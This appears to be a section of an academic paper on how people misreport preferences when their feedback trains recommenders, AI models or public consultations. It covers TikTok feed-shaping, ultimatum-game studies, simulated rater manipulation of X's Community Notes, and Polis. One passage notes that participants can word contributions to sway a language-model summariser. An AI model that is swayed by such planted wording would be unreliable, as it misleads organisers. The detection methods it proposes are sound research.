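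Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American users of TikTok. About 60% said they tried to shape their feed, but much of this was honest, such as watching what they wanted to see more of or using likes and follows. Some watched videos they disliked so that the platform would keep showing them that type. Nine said that if TikTok had a private mode, they would use it to watch things they liked but did not want filling their feed.

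Haupt and colleagues also built a model in which a platform observes what new users watch, then uses this to recommend videos. Users with minority tastes exaggerate them, and may avoid popular videos they would enjoy, so that the platform does not classify them as part of the majority. This makes honest members of the same minority harder to recognise. Suppose nurses make up a fifth of users. In their first week, nurses watch an average of six clinical videos and other users watch two, with both counts following Poisson distributions, as in the model. If the platform assigns each user to the more probable group given her viewing, it correctly classifies an honest nurse 71% of the time. If the other nurses exaggerate and watch nine on average, a user must watch more clinical videos to be classified as a nurse, and the platform correctly classifies the honest one only 55% of the time.

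This loss can occur without interdependent values. Every user in the model knows what she likes, and other users' behaviour affects only how the platform interprets hers. The platform also has the same goal as its users. People misreport because a click conveys too little. A user might "like" a punk song she thinks is bad because she wants the platform to know that she likes punk. A developer can remove this motive by asking about each thing separately. If users of an assistant give a thumbs-down to accurate answers because they are too long, a separate button for length would let them rate both accuracy and length truthfully.

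On some social media platforms, users have also urged each other to interact with posts they believe the algorithm suppresses. In theory, such a campaign can help people who don't take part. A recommender that learns only broad patterns of taste may never show a video to the few people who would love it. If enough other users falsely signal interest by clicking on the video, the recommender may start showing it to those few people, and may also do better by its own measure of success. Here too, private values are enough to explain why people join in.

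### People who know they are training an AI

In the experiments that Treiman and colleagues published in 2023, people played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Participants were always the second player, and each received 24 offers of $1 to $6.

In the first experiment, about half of the 213 participants knew that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. The two groups accepted larger offers about equally often. The second experiment added a group who knew that only other people would face the AI. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly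 from each other. People were therefore willing to give up money to train an AI that they would not face themselves.

Participants gave up little money by rejecting offers. Only one round, picked at random, counted towards their bonus, and they received 5% of what they had earned in it, so rejecting an offer of $3 meant a 1-in-24 chance of losing 15 cents. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, which may have made them feel watched.

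Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift in five experiments. They then told returning participants that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour, although a strategic player would have gone back to taking the money. Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) reports that the researchers had not asked participants about their motives, and that Kool thought people might not have been considering the future consequences.

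A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tested this more directly. Participants' responses to offers would teach an AI how to respond to offers that the participants or other people would make in a later session. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would have accepted low offers, because she would have kept the money and taught the AI to accept low offers from her later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that participants were relying more on intuition than on calculation.

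Whether this counts as misreporting depends on what the person was asked. A person who would take $2 herself may sincerely want AI systems to offer people more. By rejecting the $2, she truthfully reports what she wants from the AI but misrepresents what she would normally do. Similarly, a rater might enjoy a flattering answer but pick a blunt one because she thinks an assistant should not flatter people. Her rating would mislead a developer who wanted to know what users enjoy, but not one who wanted to know how they think the assistant should behave. Developers could specify in the rating instructions which of the two they want to know.

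The ultimatum game also gives no evidence of interdependent values. Participants could see every amount of money, and nobody had information that would have changed another person's mind about a fair split. Concern for the strangers who would face the AI is an allocative externality, which is compatible with private values.

People also adapt to what they think an AI is looking for. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found that people presented themselves as more analytical when an AI assessed them, because they believed AI particularly values analytical traits (*AI assessment changes human behavior*). Their research focused on situations such as selecting job candidates, where a person has an obvious stake and nobody combines the answers into a shared rule. But a company that uses an AI interviewer to consult the public might also get more arguments and fewer feelings than people would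 have expressed to a human.

### Raters who hide helpful notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social media platform X, turns many people's ratings into one decision for everybody. Volunteers write notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The aim is to publish notes that people find helpful even if they usually disagree with each other. Like a developer training a reward model, X fits a statistical model to the ratings. It predicts each rating as

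overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

Suppose a note has a leaning of 0.3. The last term adds 0.24 to the predicted rating of someone with a leaning of 0.8 and subtracts 0.24 for someone with a leaning of −0.8. If only the first kind of rater likes the note, the model attributes this to their shared leaning. If both kinds like it, the note's estimated helpfulness rises. X publishes the note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

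Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. Each dataset had 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings, with the mix of ratings and the number of ratings per note matched to real data. They made some raters manipulators, who rated helpful notes that leaned one way as if they were unhelpful and rated all other notes honestly.

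When about 20% of raters were coordinated manipulators, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes appeared as before. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes required 5% to 19% of raters to be manipulators, with fewer needed when honest raters were politically polarised or mostly rated notes from one side.

X filters out raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's verdicts. In the simulations, this filter caught most manipulators when there were few of them, but a larger group could change the verdicts themselves, which made its ratings look accurate. Raters who marked down every helpful note, without coordinating, defeated the filter once they made up about 12% of all raters.

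These simulations involved no real people, so they show how many manipulators would be enough, but not how many there are. Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating on X, but a partisan who marks down an opponent's note may honestly think it is bad. X published only 8.3% of the notes that volunteers submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, but this doesn't prove manipulation, because the simulated system often failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes even when all raters were honest.

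A fifth of all raters on X would be more than 200,000 people, more than most campaigns could organize. But a note in the simulations received only 92 ratings on average, so a fifth would be about 18. Truong and colleagues did not test a small group that concentrates on a single note, so it is unclear whether 18 people could suppress one. If they could, an AI developer who relies on a few dozen ratings of a rare but dangerous kind of answer would face the same risk.

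The simulated manipulators want a note hidden regardless of what anyone else knows, so their behaviour requires only private values. The readers' values depend on others' information, because a note is useful to them only if it can change what they believe. This makes Community Notes more like a consultation about medical answers than the music player is. Someone with a stake in the outcome knows that the evidence is sound, but gives a false report to keep it from people whose minds it might change.

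### Votes in real consultations

Consultations come closest to the case that matters here, but their votes are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the voters really wanted. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng traced Taiwan's 2015 Polis consultation on Uber day by day. On the second day of voting, eleven statements appeared in less than 50 minutes, all critical of Uber or of the government for tolerating it. Moderators deleted four of them, possibly because they were too long. Moats and Tseng think a moderator probably wrote another statement as a shorter replacement, arguing that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens did not need to give their opinions. By the end, that statement had received more negative votes than any other.

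This burst of statements could have come from an organised campaign by taxi drivers, one angry person, or several people who had just heard about the consultation. Even if it was organised, the writers may have meant what they wrote. Moats and Tseng mention a clearer case of mobilisation in Denmark, where unionised teachers flooded a local authority's Facebook page about the future of its schools with messages that questioned the whole process. Nothing in the account suggests that the teachers misreported their views. If the authority had treated every coordinated group as manipulators, it would have thrown out the opinions of some of the people who knew the schools best.

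The changes in opinion during the Uber consultation are just as ambiguous. According to Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, one opinion group argued that Uber let drivers join several fleets, whereas taxis in large cities had to belong to one, and some taxi drivers moved to that group after reading this. If they learned something new about Uber, their values were interdependent. But the statement may have persuaded them without telling them anything new, or they may have voted strategically, since a vote can count for more in a smaller group.

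The instructions in vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* told participants that the system was not a head count and that many people with the same opinion would appear as a single point. This may have discouraged people from recruiting supporters to sway the result, but it does not show whether anyone voted honestly. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, a case study from the organisation behind Polis, does not mention manipulation or any checks for it.

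Other checks have looked for bad data more than for strategic voting. The study of 119 Polis conversations left out suspicious conversations, and Collective Constitutional AI screened participants and statements. These checks help against carelessness and trolling, but neither would catch a participant who voted against rules she liked to help her favourite rule, because her votes would look like those of someone who disliked those rules.

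When a consultation uses a language model to summarise what people write, a participant can also word her contribution to sway the model instead of the other participants. Truong and colleagues note that language models are vulnerable to manipulation. Organisers could look for this by producing the summary several times, leaving out different contributions each time, and reading closely any text that changes the result more than its content seems to justify.

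### How to tell private from interdependent values

Even proof that people exaggerate would not show that their values are interdependent, because under some rules people have more reason to exaggerate when values are private. Suppose that user 1 in the running example expects user 2 to be honest and thinks all his possible signals are equally likely. If the developer adds up the two reports and charges nobody, her best report is her signal divided by β, up to the limit of the scale. She therefore exaggerates most when values are private and not at all when they are common.

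This reverses if the developer chooses the Permissive policy only when both users vote for it. Suppose user 1's signal is −0.1. Her vote matters only when user 2 votes for the Permissive policy. If he votes according to his own signal, his signal in those cases is positive and averages 0.5. At β = 1/2, the policy is worth −0.1 + 0.25 = 0.15 to her on average when her vote matters, so she should vote for it despite her own signal. At β = 0, she should vote against it.

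| β | Best report when the developer adds up reports (signal 0.3) | Best vote when both must agree (signal −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Cautious |
| 1/2 | 0.6 | Permissive |
| 1 | 0.3 | Permissive |

Researchers could test these predictions in a laboratory by giving participants their signals and varying only how much each person's payment depends on the other's signal. Because the researchers would know every true signal, they could measure each lie exactly. If participants exaggerated just as much at β = 1 as at β = 0, the cause would probably be habit or confusion.

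The organisers of a real consultation do not know people's true views, so they need a comparison to detect misreporting. They could ask one group for answers that will affect the rules and another for answers that will go only to independent researchers, but the groups might also differ because people think harder when their answers count. A better comparison would use two groups whose answers both count, one under a rule that rewards exaggeration and the other under a rule that is strategyproof with private values. The organisers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% support. They might still miss misreporting if supporters and opponents exaggerated equally, so they should compare how extreme the answers are as well as the averages.

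We would learn more about interdependence from lies about evidence than from lies about preferences. A supplement seller has a reason to claim falsely that frank answers have never given her a wrong dose only if she thinks this will change what other participants want or what the developer decides. If everyone's wishes were private and the developer counted only wishes, she would gain nothing from the lie. In the music player and the ultimatum game, nobody had evidence of this kind to lie about.

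Organisers could collect such data by having each participant put ten medical questions to the assistant and report how many answers were wrong. With the participants' consent, they would keep the logs and have experts check them. They would tell a random half of the participants that others will read their reports before voting, and the other half that only the researchers will see them. They would promise both halves not to use the reports in any other way. Honest mistakes should be about equally common in both halves, so any additional errors in the first half that favour the participant's own side would suggest an attempt to change other people's wishes. The organisers could then show voters the checked results and see how many change their votes, to test whether those wishes depend on the evidence.
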